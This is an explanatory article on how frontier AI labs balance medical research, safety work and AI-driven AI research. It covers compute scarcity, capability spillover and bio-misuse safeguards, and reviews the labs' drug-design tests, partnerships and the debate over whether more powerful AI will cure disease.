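# Medical research, safety work and recursive self-improvement at frontier AI labs

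## What frontier labs are pursuing and how the aims can conflict

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In *Two Anthropics*, the commentator Dubach describes the frontier as "the leading edge of general-purpose model capability", so a company that builds only an excellent program for reading X-rays is not a frontier lab.

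Frontier labs are trying to cure disease, make AI safe and use AI to build better AI, all at the same time. These aims draw on the same staff and machines, and often the same models. The companies also present these aims together in their own publications. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) lists five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and expanding human flourishing. The first benefit the report describes is in medicine, where Anthropic's AI model, Claude, designed small proteins as an early step towards new drugs. Google's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, recently raised $2.1 billion, according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix*.

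### Compute and why it is scarce

Compute is the computing power a lab uses to run experiments, train and test AI models, and answer customers' requests with them. It is usually measured in chip-hours, each equal to one specialised chip working for one hour.

The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, according to an Epoch AI analysis of the labs' share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Money alone does not remove the shortage,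 because chip factories and power grids take time to expand.

Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they need compute to do their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the methods used, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers". A method that gets the same result from a third of the chips is a multiplier of three. Researchers need chips to test their ideas for such methods. Cotra's simplest model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so progress on methods rises with the square root of each. Quadrupling labour on the same chips then only doubles the pace. The equal weighting is an assumption, but it shows why a research team that loses compute cannot easily make up the loss by hiring.

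### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims to make AI models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended, resist misuse and remain open to oversight. Anthropic's *Research* page gives examples of safety research. An alignment team studies the risks of models and looks for ways to keep future ones honest and harmless, an interpretability team examines how models work internally, and a "red team" stress-tests them to find out what they can do. Safety work also includes building safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

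The two definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which is hard to infer from the work. A model first learns from huge amounts of text, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this second stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. An engineer who improves that stage is therefore doing both kinds of research at once.

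Any figure for "safety research" therefore depends on what is counted as safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of the labs' published output, used a language model to estimate from the titles of papers and posts whether each concerned safety, capabilities or something else. That is a reasonable way to sort a large number of publications, but a title is weak evidence of a project's purpose.

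### Recursive self-improvement

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He reasoned that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

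Recursive self-improvement now means AI systems building their more capable successors. It is "full" when the process needs no human work, but usage varies. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves the term for the full case and calls the growing delegation of research and development to AI "AI R&D automation". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the term to the partial kind already under way.

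According to company figures that the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Scribner reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with people still directing the experiments. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

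Experts disagree about how much further this will go. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought a group of them together in July 2025 to discuss the question, and its *When AI Builds AI* (2026) records where they agreed and where they disagreed.

### Two senses of dual use

Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. At frontier labs, the term covers two different situations.

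The same biological knowledge can be used to heal or to harm. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone trying to make a more dangerous virus. Uplift is the extra ability that an AI model gives a person attempting a task, compared with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift because the textbook is already available, but one that works out why an experiment failed and suggests a fix may provide a lot.

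General AI progress is dual-use in a broader sense because it brings both cures and hazards. In one essay, Amodei says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and also warns of lost control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, writes in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* that more advanced AI could produce novel cures, but that automating AI research could introduce serious risks. According to AISI, faster AI research makes all dual-use abilities arrive sooner, including those useful for hacking and biological attacks.

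Dangerous biology requests and improvements in a model's general abilities call for different precautions. A lab can try to block the dangerous requests and answer the rest, though imperfectly. No such filter can separate cures from hazards when a model's general ability to reason and plan improves, so the lab has to decide how fast to proceed and what to have in place beforehand.

### Three ways the aims can conflict

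The most obvious conflict is over staff and compute. A chip-hour used to screen drug candidates is one that a safety team cannot use to test a model for deception. The worry is diversion, meaning that safety research loses staff, compute or attention it would have kept without a rival aim. A medical programme diverts resources if it takes over chips the safety team was about to use, but not if it brings its own funding and hires biologists who would never have joined a safety team. Axios predicts a "fraught debate" within two or three years about how much computing capacity should go to medical research, although the problems it discusses are security risks and public anger over data centres, not lost safety research.

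A subtler conflict comes from capability spillover, a gain in general capability that results from work done for another purpose, such as medicine or safety. For example, a model trained to plan long series of laboratory experiments may also become better at planning machine-learning experiments. The medical project would then speed up the building of the next model, even though nobody chose that. Skills may also transfer in the other direction. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects systems capable of automated AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. If that is right, a lab will find it hard to run an ambitious medical programme without affecting the pace of AI development, and equally hard to say which aim a given advance serves.

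The third conflict, between aiding medical research and preventing biological misuse, can arise within a single product. Anthropic put strict safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model after concluding that it could give "significant uplift" to a bad actor, Axios reports. Tighter screening stops more would-be attackers but also turns away more scientists with legitimate questions about the same viruses.

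### Three ways the aims can support one another

Revenue can pay for safety work, and a lab without customers cannot keep doing expensive frontier research for long. According to Dubach, Anthropic was founded on the reasoning that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so those labs have to stay there. Their competition on safety will then lead rivals to improve their own safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Income from medicine could help fund this strategy. But a lab can spend a drug company's money on a larger training run as easily as on a safety test, and Dubach thinks the hoped-for competition on safety is now "colliding with the company Anthropic became".

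The aims can also share methods. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) an open question in safety research, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents made much more progress than two human researchers, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. For this safety work, the agents designed experiments, ran them and interpreted the results, which are the same skills that make AI useful for building AI.

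Finally, medical results can win public and political goodwill. Lloyd Price, a partner at the advisory firm Nelson Advisors, told Axios that the labs' move into health care is "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play", and that real medical advances could change how people see a technology they now regard as an environmental and security risk. This is the weakest of the three connections to safety, because a company might use that goodwill either to argue for strict safety rules or to avoid regulation.

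### Shrinking and lagging

People who say that safety research is losing out may mean that it is shrinking, or that it is growing too slowly for the risk. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety. A year later it has 4,000 employees, 200 of whom work on safety. The safety team has doubled, but its share of the staff has halved from 10% to 5%. Either a spokesman citing the growth or a critic citing the smaller share would be accurate. The lab may also have diverted posts from safety even though the team grew. If it would have hired 150 more safety researchers without a new medical programme, but hired only 100, it diverted 50 posts.

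These numbers don't show whether 200 people are enough, which depends on what the new models can do, how well the lab can test and control them, and how soon the next ones will arrive. The team may be further behind than it was with 100 people if the models have become much more dangerous, or it may have caught up if better tools have made its work easier.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week of data cannot show a trend. The percentage is also a poor guide to total effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic points out in IT之家's account.

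There are other signs that testing and review can lag behind AI progress even when no one cuts a safety budget. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Inside Anthropic, engineers with AI help began to produce code faster than their colleagues could check it, and human review became a bottleneck.

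Some lag between safety research and capabilities may be unavoidable, since researchers learn much about how models go wrong by studying existing ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the faults that mattered. He now considers current models rich enough to learn from, and argues that investing in risk prevention is not sufficient without time for that work to keep up. This is the case for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. A lab that has diverted compute from safety research can repair the damage by returning it. More compute may also help when the research is lagging, but the lab may have to hold back its next model as well.

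## The labs' medical programmes and their results so far

How many resources a medical programme could take from safety research depends on what it involves. Most often a lab sells its general models to drug companies, hospitals and the public, which requires little beyond what the rest of its business already needs. Some labs also build specialised models for biology, which need their own training runs and experts. A few develop drugs themselves, which can occupy scientists and laboratories for a decade. Until recently, dedicated start-ups and "secretive big pharma divisions" did this work, according to pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*.

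### From idea to approved medicine

Drug developers first pick a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and design or find a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in the laboratory to see whether it attaches to the target and has a useful effect on living cells. Then they test it in animals to learn whether it works in a whole body and at what dose it becomes harmful. After that they can ask a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, for permission to give it to people.

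Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety and find a dose. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the regulator relies heavily on that comparison when deciding whether to approve the drug.

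Most drug candidates fail during development. According to The Decoder, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%. At that rate, more than four in five candidates would still fail.

### General models for drug companies

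Anthropic's main product for scientists is Claude Science, which it launched on 30 June 2026. The platform combines more than 60 scientific databases and computing tools, according to Poltorak (2026) in *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug*. According to MedCity News (2026), a researcher can type one instruction, such as a request to screen for a promising compound, and the system runs the whole analysis and returns the results.

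One of Anthropic's own tests gives an idea of the time this saves. Chemists who make a compound have to confirm its identity and purity by interpreting raw data from two kinds of instrument. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 was given the raw files for one routine sample and a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned finished results in 23 minutes for one instrument and 19 for the other, and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's own 96.33%. It first reported that four peaks in the data had disappeared after a follow-up check, then corrected the number to two.

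The laboratory took four days to report on the same sample, but most of that was waiting time. It recorded about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum from the first instrument. Such a tool would help a laboratory with a long queue much more than one without a queue.

Drug companies are interested in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* includes endorsements from executives at Bristol Myers Squibb and Genentech. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk agreed in September 2026 to try Claude Science on selected parts of its research, and did not disclose the terms. Academic laboratories use the models too. According to Fortune (2026), the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute use Claude agents to analyse and annotate data, which can otherwise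 stretch a project over years. These agreements are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that any medicine will arrive sooner.

### Models for doctors and patients

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot and ask questions about the data. OpenAI said at launch that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health.

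OpenAI also helped test a model in working clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and flagged likely mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards.

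Microsoft has reported a much larger advantage in a simulation. Its system, MAI-DxO, works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests one after another. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

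The journal's cases are a harsh test for a generalist, who would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are closer to everyday work, and on them the gap narrowed from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still very large.

A simulated case also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), which introduced MAI-DxO, a language model held the case file and released findings on request. If asked for a test that the original doctors had never ordered, it made up a plausible result. A real patient may forget a symptom or get worse while waiting for a scan, and an unnecessary test can do harm. Microsoft's scores measure diagnostic accuracy, and only a trial in real hospitals could establish whether patients do better as a result.

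### Specialised models for biology

The best-known specialised model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Its second version appeared in 2020 and earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists find a place where a drug could attach, so AlphaFold helps at the very start of drug development, before researchers have found a drug.

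OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences trained a small experimental model on biological data and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that laboratory cells treated with the redesigned proteins showed more than 50 times as much of the markers of that change as those treated with the natural proteins, though this is still several steps away from a treatment. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research and drug discovery.

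The distinction between general and specialised models matters less now that general models can operate the specialised ones. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins for others, describes an emerging arrangement in which a general model plans the work, specialised models design the molecules and an automated laboratory makes and measures them. Anthropic has tested Claude in the planning role twice, and Adaptyv Bio did laboratory work for both tests.

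### The protein-binder test

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. In the first test, Anthropic asked Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. This has historically taken specialists weeks or months per target.

The company picked targets that researchers often use as benchmarks and added two newer ones, so that Claude could not simply look up earlier successes. Claude had to deliver 30 designs for each target. It chose where on the target each design should attach, ran publicly available design models, improved the candidates over several rounds and picked the best. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then made the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets. Anthropic dropped one of the original 16 targets because the protein clumped and gave unclear results.

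Claude succeeded on 14 of the remaining 15 targets, with 354 binders from 1,320 designs. When it worked on all the targets in a single 48-hour session, 22.6% of the designs from Claude Opus 4.8 bound, and 26.7% of those from the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. With a separate 24-hour session for each target, Mythos Preview reached 35.1%. On at least six targets some of the binders had high affinity, which Anthropic defines as a dissociation constant below 10 nanomolar. (The dissociation constant is the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied, so a lower number means a tighter grip.)

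Anthropic compares these rates with the 10–15% typical of protein design projects today. The comparison is rough because the typical figure comes from a public database with its own mix of targets, and Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. The protein RBX1 allows a better comparison, because Adaptyv Bio had run an open competition on it. For RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entrants' designs, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

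None of 90 designs bound reliably to maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to attach to. Anthropic does not know why Mythos Preview also failed on TNFα, a protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, when the weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded.

According to Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the company gave Claude the working knowledge for a binder design project in one long prompt, but did not suggest a binding site or sequence for any target. The test therefore measured how well Claude could stand in for the expert who runs the design tools, which other scientists had built.

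In the single-target sessions, Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, for each target, which comes to about $10,000 at $4 an hour. All 15 targets together would take at most 37,500 chip-hours, which a data centre with 100,000 such chips supplies in less than 23 minutes. This excludes the cost of running Claude itself, which Anthropic did not cap. Still, losing this much chip time would barely affect a safety team.

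All of these results come from the first laboratory stage. Anthropic points out that minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and that a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, has since scored higher on a much smaller test. Half of its 12 designs bound, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026). With so few designs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

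### The scorpion-toxin test

In the second test, described in *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to design minibinders against these toxins. Anthropic developed the prompt and four follow-ups with Citrini Research, an investment research firm. Scorpions sting at least 1.2 million people a year and kill more than 3,250, mostly children. Manufacturers still make antivenom by injecting animals such as horses with venom and collecting the antibodies.

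InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок. ШІ Claude за три дні розробив сотні тисяч білків* (2026) reports that Claude generated 318,484 candidate proteins in 64 hours with 12 design tools and chose 180 of them for laboratory testing. Researchers then used the model to add 31 more, for a total of 211. To pass, a design had to bind its toxin in both outside laboratories, reach a set binding strength, and show no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein.

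Seventeen designs (8%) passed, covering four of the five toxins. Claude did best on the simpler task of targeting a single toxin, where 11 of 60 designs passed. All the designs meant to bind several toxins at once failed. Binding several matters for a real antivenom because venom is a mixture and a doctor may not know which species stung the patient.

Nobody has shown that any of the 17 proteins can neutralise venom, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) points out. A protein can attach to a toxin without stopping it from harming nerves. University researchers had already gone further with snake toxins. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU, 2025) reports that a team led by David Baker and Timothy Patrick Jenkins used deep-learning tools to design proteins against one important class of cobra toxins. Among mice given lethal doses of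 those toxins, 80–100% of those treated with the proteins survived. The proteins did not yet protect against whole venom. Claude's scorpion designs are one stage behind that work, though Claude needed far less expert help.

### Six drug-development partnerships

Anthropic has also used Claude to work on other organisations' medicines. In *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), it announced research partnerships with six organisations. 龙 gives the fullest account of their results in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

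| Partner | Work with Claude | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigned part of the genetic instructions for CAR-T therapy, in which engineered immune cells attack cancer | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard one; cells made about 10 times as many receptors and killed tumour cells better | Laboratory |
| Divergence Labs | Designed antibodies against food allergy that pull IgE, the molecule behind allergic reactions, off immune cells | Of about 35,000 designs, early screening found 20 that remove IgE, three of them better than the standard drug | Laboratory |
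| BigHat Biosciences | Helped to improve existing candidate molecules | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks; the best bound more than 10 times as tightly | Laboratory |
| Enveda | Checked manufacturing documents and drafted regulatory ones | Found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in 1,061 pages, and seven they had missed | Manufacturing and regulatory paperwork |
| The Column Group | Built a tool for judging which targets are worth pursuing | Assessed 45 pairs of target and disease | Choice of target |
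| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analysed trial plans and estimated the chance of success | A first analysis from one prompt, in place of several days' work | Planning of early human trials |

The Divergence result is the most impressive as biology because it includes a comparison with a drug that doctors already use. Claude's contribution at BigHat is harder to judge, since the company's own method already combined AI with an automated laboratory. Midway through the project, Claude and the researchers re-examined the raw data and changed the experiments and the measures of success, so they share credit for the gains.

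Enveda's result may save the most time in the near term, though it doesn't involve finding new molecules. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their hours on documents. With Claude, reviewing 1,061 pages took less than three hours of human time, down from more than 25. Claude also drafted one regulatory document in four hours, which usually takes people about three months. Someone still has to check the draft.

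### Drugs developed in-house

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the best-funded programme, Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the work on AlphaFold. Isomorphic recently raised $2.1 billion. It has research agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, and is also developing its own medicines. In January 2026 it still had no drug in human trials. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind, expected at the time that the first trials would begin by the end of the year. He had earlier hoped they would begin by the end of 2025.

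Anthropic started its own drug programme in June 2026, the same day it launched Claude Science. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) describes the launches, along with grants for rare-disease research, as a broad and rapid push into the health-care market. The programme covers early work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also expects the experience to help it build better models.

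In July, Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. According to *Anthropic rachète la biotech d'un seul chercheur qui pilotait 11 labos* (Lausson, 2026), Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, including the contracts and emails, and took one treatment from idea to mouse results in under 18 months. He also had part-time scientific advisers and funding from the investment firm Atlas Venture. Anthropic has not disclosed the price.

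Mithril's two projects were the first in Anthropic's programme. Both concern rare inherited forms of muscular dystrophy in which the link between muscle cells and the tissue around them breaks down. The proposed treatment is an antibody with one end that binds to the muscle cell and another that binds to the surrounding tissue, linking the two.

凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports the mouse results for one of the diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group. The increase in strength is encouraging, but the difference in deaths is weak evidence with so few animals. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the drug's favour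 about one time in seven.

If the candidate keeps doing well, Anthropic expects to be ready for a first human trial in late 2028 at the earliest. Claude may have shortened the time it took to reach the mouse experiment, but the candidate would still have to go through three trial phases. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, has said that AI cannot shorten these phases, Dataconomy reports.

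Kauderer-Abrams confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic has also built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Claude will control robots there. A spokesperson said the laboratory was "not for drug discovery specifically", and the company says it is not competing with drug companies. Deutscher infers that Anthropic may license its discoveries to them, which would spare it the enormous cost of late-stage trials. The programme could then stay fairly small even if its drugs succeed.

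So far, the labs' software has reached patients much sooner than their drugs. People already use chatbots for medical questions, and the Nairobi clinics used an AI assistant during real appointments. Claude's closest contact with a human drug trial is its planning work for Bristol Myers Squibb, on medicines the company developed itself. No frontier lab has yet won approval for a drug of its own. In November 2025, Kauderer-Abrams said in Tech Brew's *Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) that a first wave of AI-designed drugs from across the industry was just entering early trials, and that it was "too early to call it".

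## Whether curing disease requires more powerful general AI

The medical results so far came from AI models that already exist. Lab leaders nevertheless offer future cures as a reason to build stronger ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. Medicine advances slowly mainly because it has too few talented researchers.
2. General AI can do the work of such researchers.
3. More powerful AI can do more of that work, or do it better.
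4. Faster AI progress therefore brings cures sooner and saves lives.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the first full statement of this argument. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments.

Amodei's 2024 forecast starts from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for weeks and can direct laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats this definition. In the 2024 forecast, he guessed that within 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives, biology would make the progress that human biologists alone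 would have made in 50–100 years.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. In 2024 he had described such gains as possible in 7–12 years on an aggressive timetable, so both forecasts point to 2031–2036. His wording became firmer in November 2026, when Anthropic was seeking investors before its stock-market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) cites a video for those investors in which Amodei said he thought cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in under ten years.

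Other lab leaders have made similar claims, some much weaker. In recordings played in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), an interview on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks of tools that "one day can help" with problems such as curing cancer, and Hassabis says that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports bolder claims from Hassabis, who has spoken of ending disease within the next decade and of cutting drug discovery from ten years to a few weeks.

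Many doctors and drug developers rejected Amodei's November forecast. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible, Constantin reports. So did the medical researcher Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health care. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, collects these reactions and quotes Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly. Ricks expects "steady and incremental" progress because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and because proof from randomised trials in people takes so long. The argument behind the forecast could still be sound even if the date is wrong, so each step of the argument needs its own test.

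### Whether talent is what limits medicine

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to ask how much extra intelligence would help biology, given everything else that biology needs. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots hardly helps if it has run out of planes.

He thinks it would help a great deal, because a few discoveries drive most progress. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that together these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. He believes many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

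He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of researchers could pursue them at once.

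The CRISPR example is good evidence that biologists miss connections, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Nobody keeps a list of the equally promising clues from the 1980s that led nowhere, and a researcher in 1990 would have had to test those as well. Repeated success is also ambiguous, because a scientist who has made one great discovery gets better students, equipment and funding, which make a second more likely.

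Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, holds that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does, according to the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*. Her essay *AI vs Cancer* (2026) sets out how AI can and cannot help against the disease. The institute is a non-profit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

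In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky says there are already more scientists than laboratories have space and equipment for. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now. Yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed roughly flat. She argues that if more scientists and more knowledge had been enough, patients would have benefited by now.

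That is a serious problem for the view that medicine simply needs more researchers, but less so for Amodei's version, which concerns a tiny number of exceptional ones. Ten more discoveries like CRISPR might transform the field even if a tenfold increase in routine papers achieved little. But exceptional researchers also need laboratories. If thousands of AI scientists each proposed a brilliant experiment, someone would still have to choose the few that laboratories could run.

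### Whether general AI can do the work

By AI, Amodei means a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, invents methods and tells people or robots what to do in the laboratory. Critics often treat AI more narrowly, as a way to analyse data that scientists have already collected.

Claude has already run protein-design projects with little expert help. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that it has also found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If the finding holds up, it is close to the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on. But one possible mechanism is little evidence of how often AI will find others, and turning it into a treatment could take years.

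Physical research work is harder to automate. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing. After six months, his laboratory discovered that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in a dish where nobody expected one. Rodriques concludes that people will probably remain closely involved until robots can notice such things.

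Shrivastav reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, says his company evaluated about 50 AI firms that were given 10,000 compounds to analyse, and that none independently produced a viable drug. This is a reason to be wary of AI firms' sales pitches, but it is weak evidence about today's general models because the result depends on which systems the firms used and when.

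Javorsky's alternative is specialised AI. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she gives examples of models that scientists have trained on carefully chosen data for one task. Some find early breast cancer in X-ray images. Others predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. She says that small companies and universities build these tools, and that the promise of an all-purpose superintelligence gains credibility from their success.

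The strongest example for Javorsky's position is AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. She calls it a data story as much as an AI story. Scientists around the world had spent decades adding protein sequences and structures to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, and the model could not have been trained without those pairs.

But a specialised tool still needs someone to decide how to use it. Claude made those decisions in Anthropic's protein-binder test. Only one target had an open competition for comparison, and Claude's designs for it succeeded far more often than the entrants' did. The general model therefore helped, at least at the first laboratory stage. It also depended on tools and data that specialists had built, so medicine probably needs both general and specialised AI.

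Javorsky also objects to the spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure, which she puts at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. The comparison conveys scale but doesn't measure what cancer research has lost, because most AI infrastructure serves other purposes and its investors would not necessarily have funded medicine instead. The amount of money that has moved from biotechnology to AI would be more relevant. Javorsky says venture funding for new biotechnology ideas is at a ten-year low, which fits her concern but doesn't show that AI investment caused the decline.

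### Why stronger AI may still lack data

A mathematician or an AI model can prove a theorem and check the proof by reasoning alone. Javorsky points out that a model working on physics can also rely on well-established laws, whereas biology has no comparable set of rules. Scientists can't work out from first principles what a drug will do in a human body.

McCarty gives the example of a biologist moving a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli*. Nobody can reliably predict whether the cell will make a working protein. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes still have unknown functions.

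Getting the missing data takes time. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires it. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell about 200-fold in 25 years but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty expects AI to speed up biology, but thinks researchers first need faster experiments and better measurements, partly because future models will have to learn from the results.

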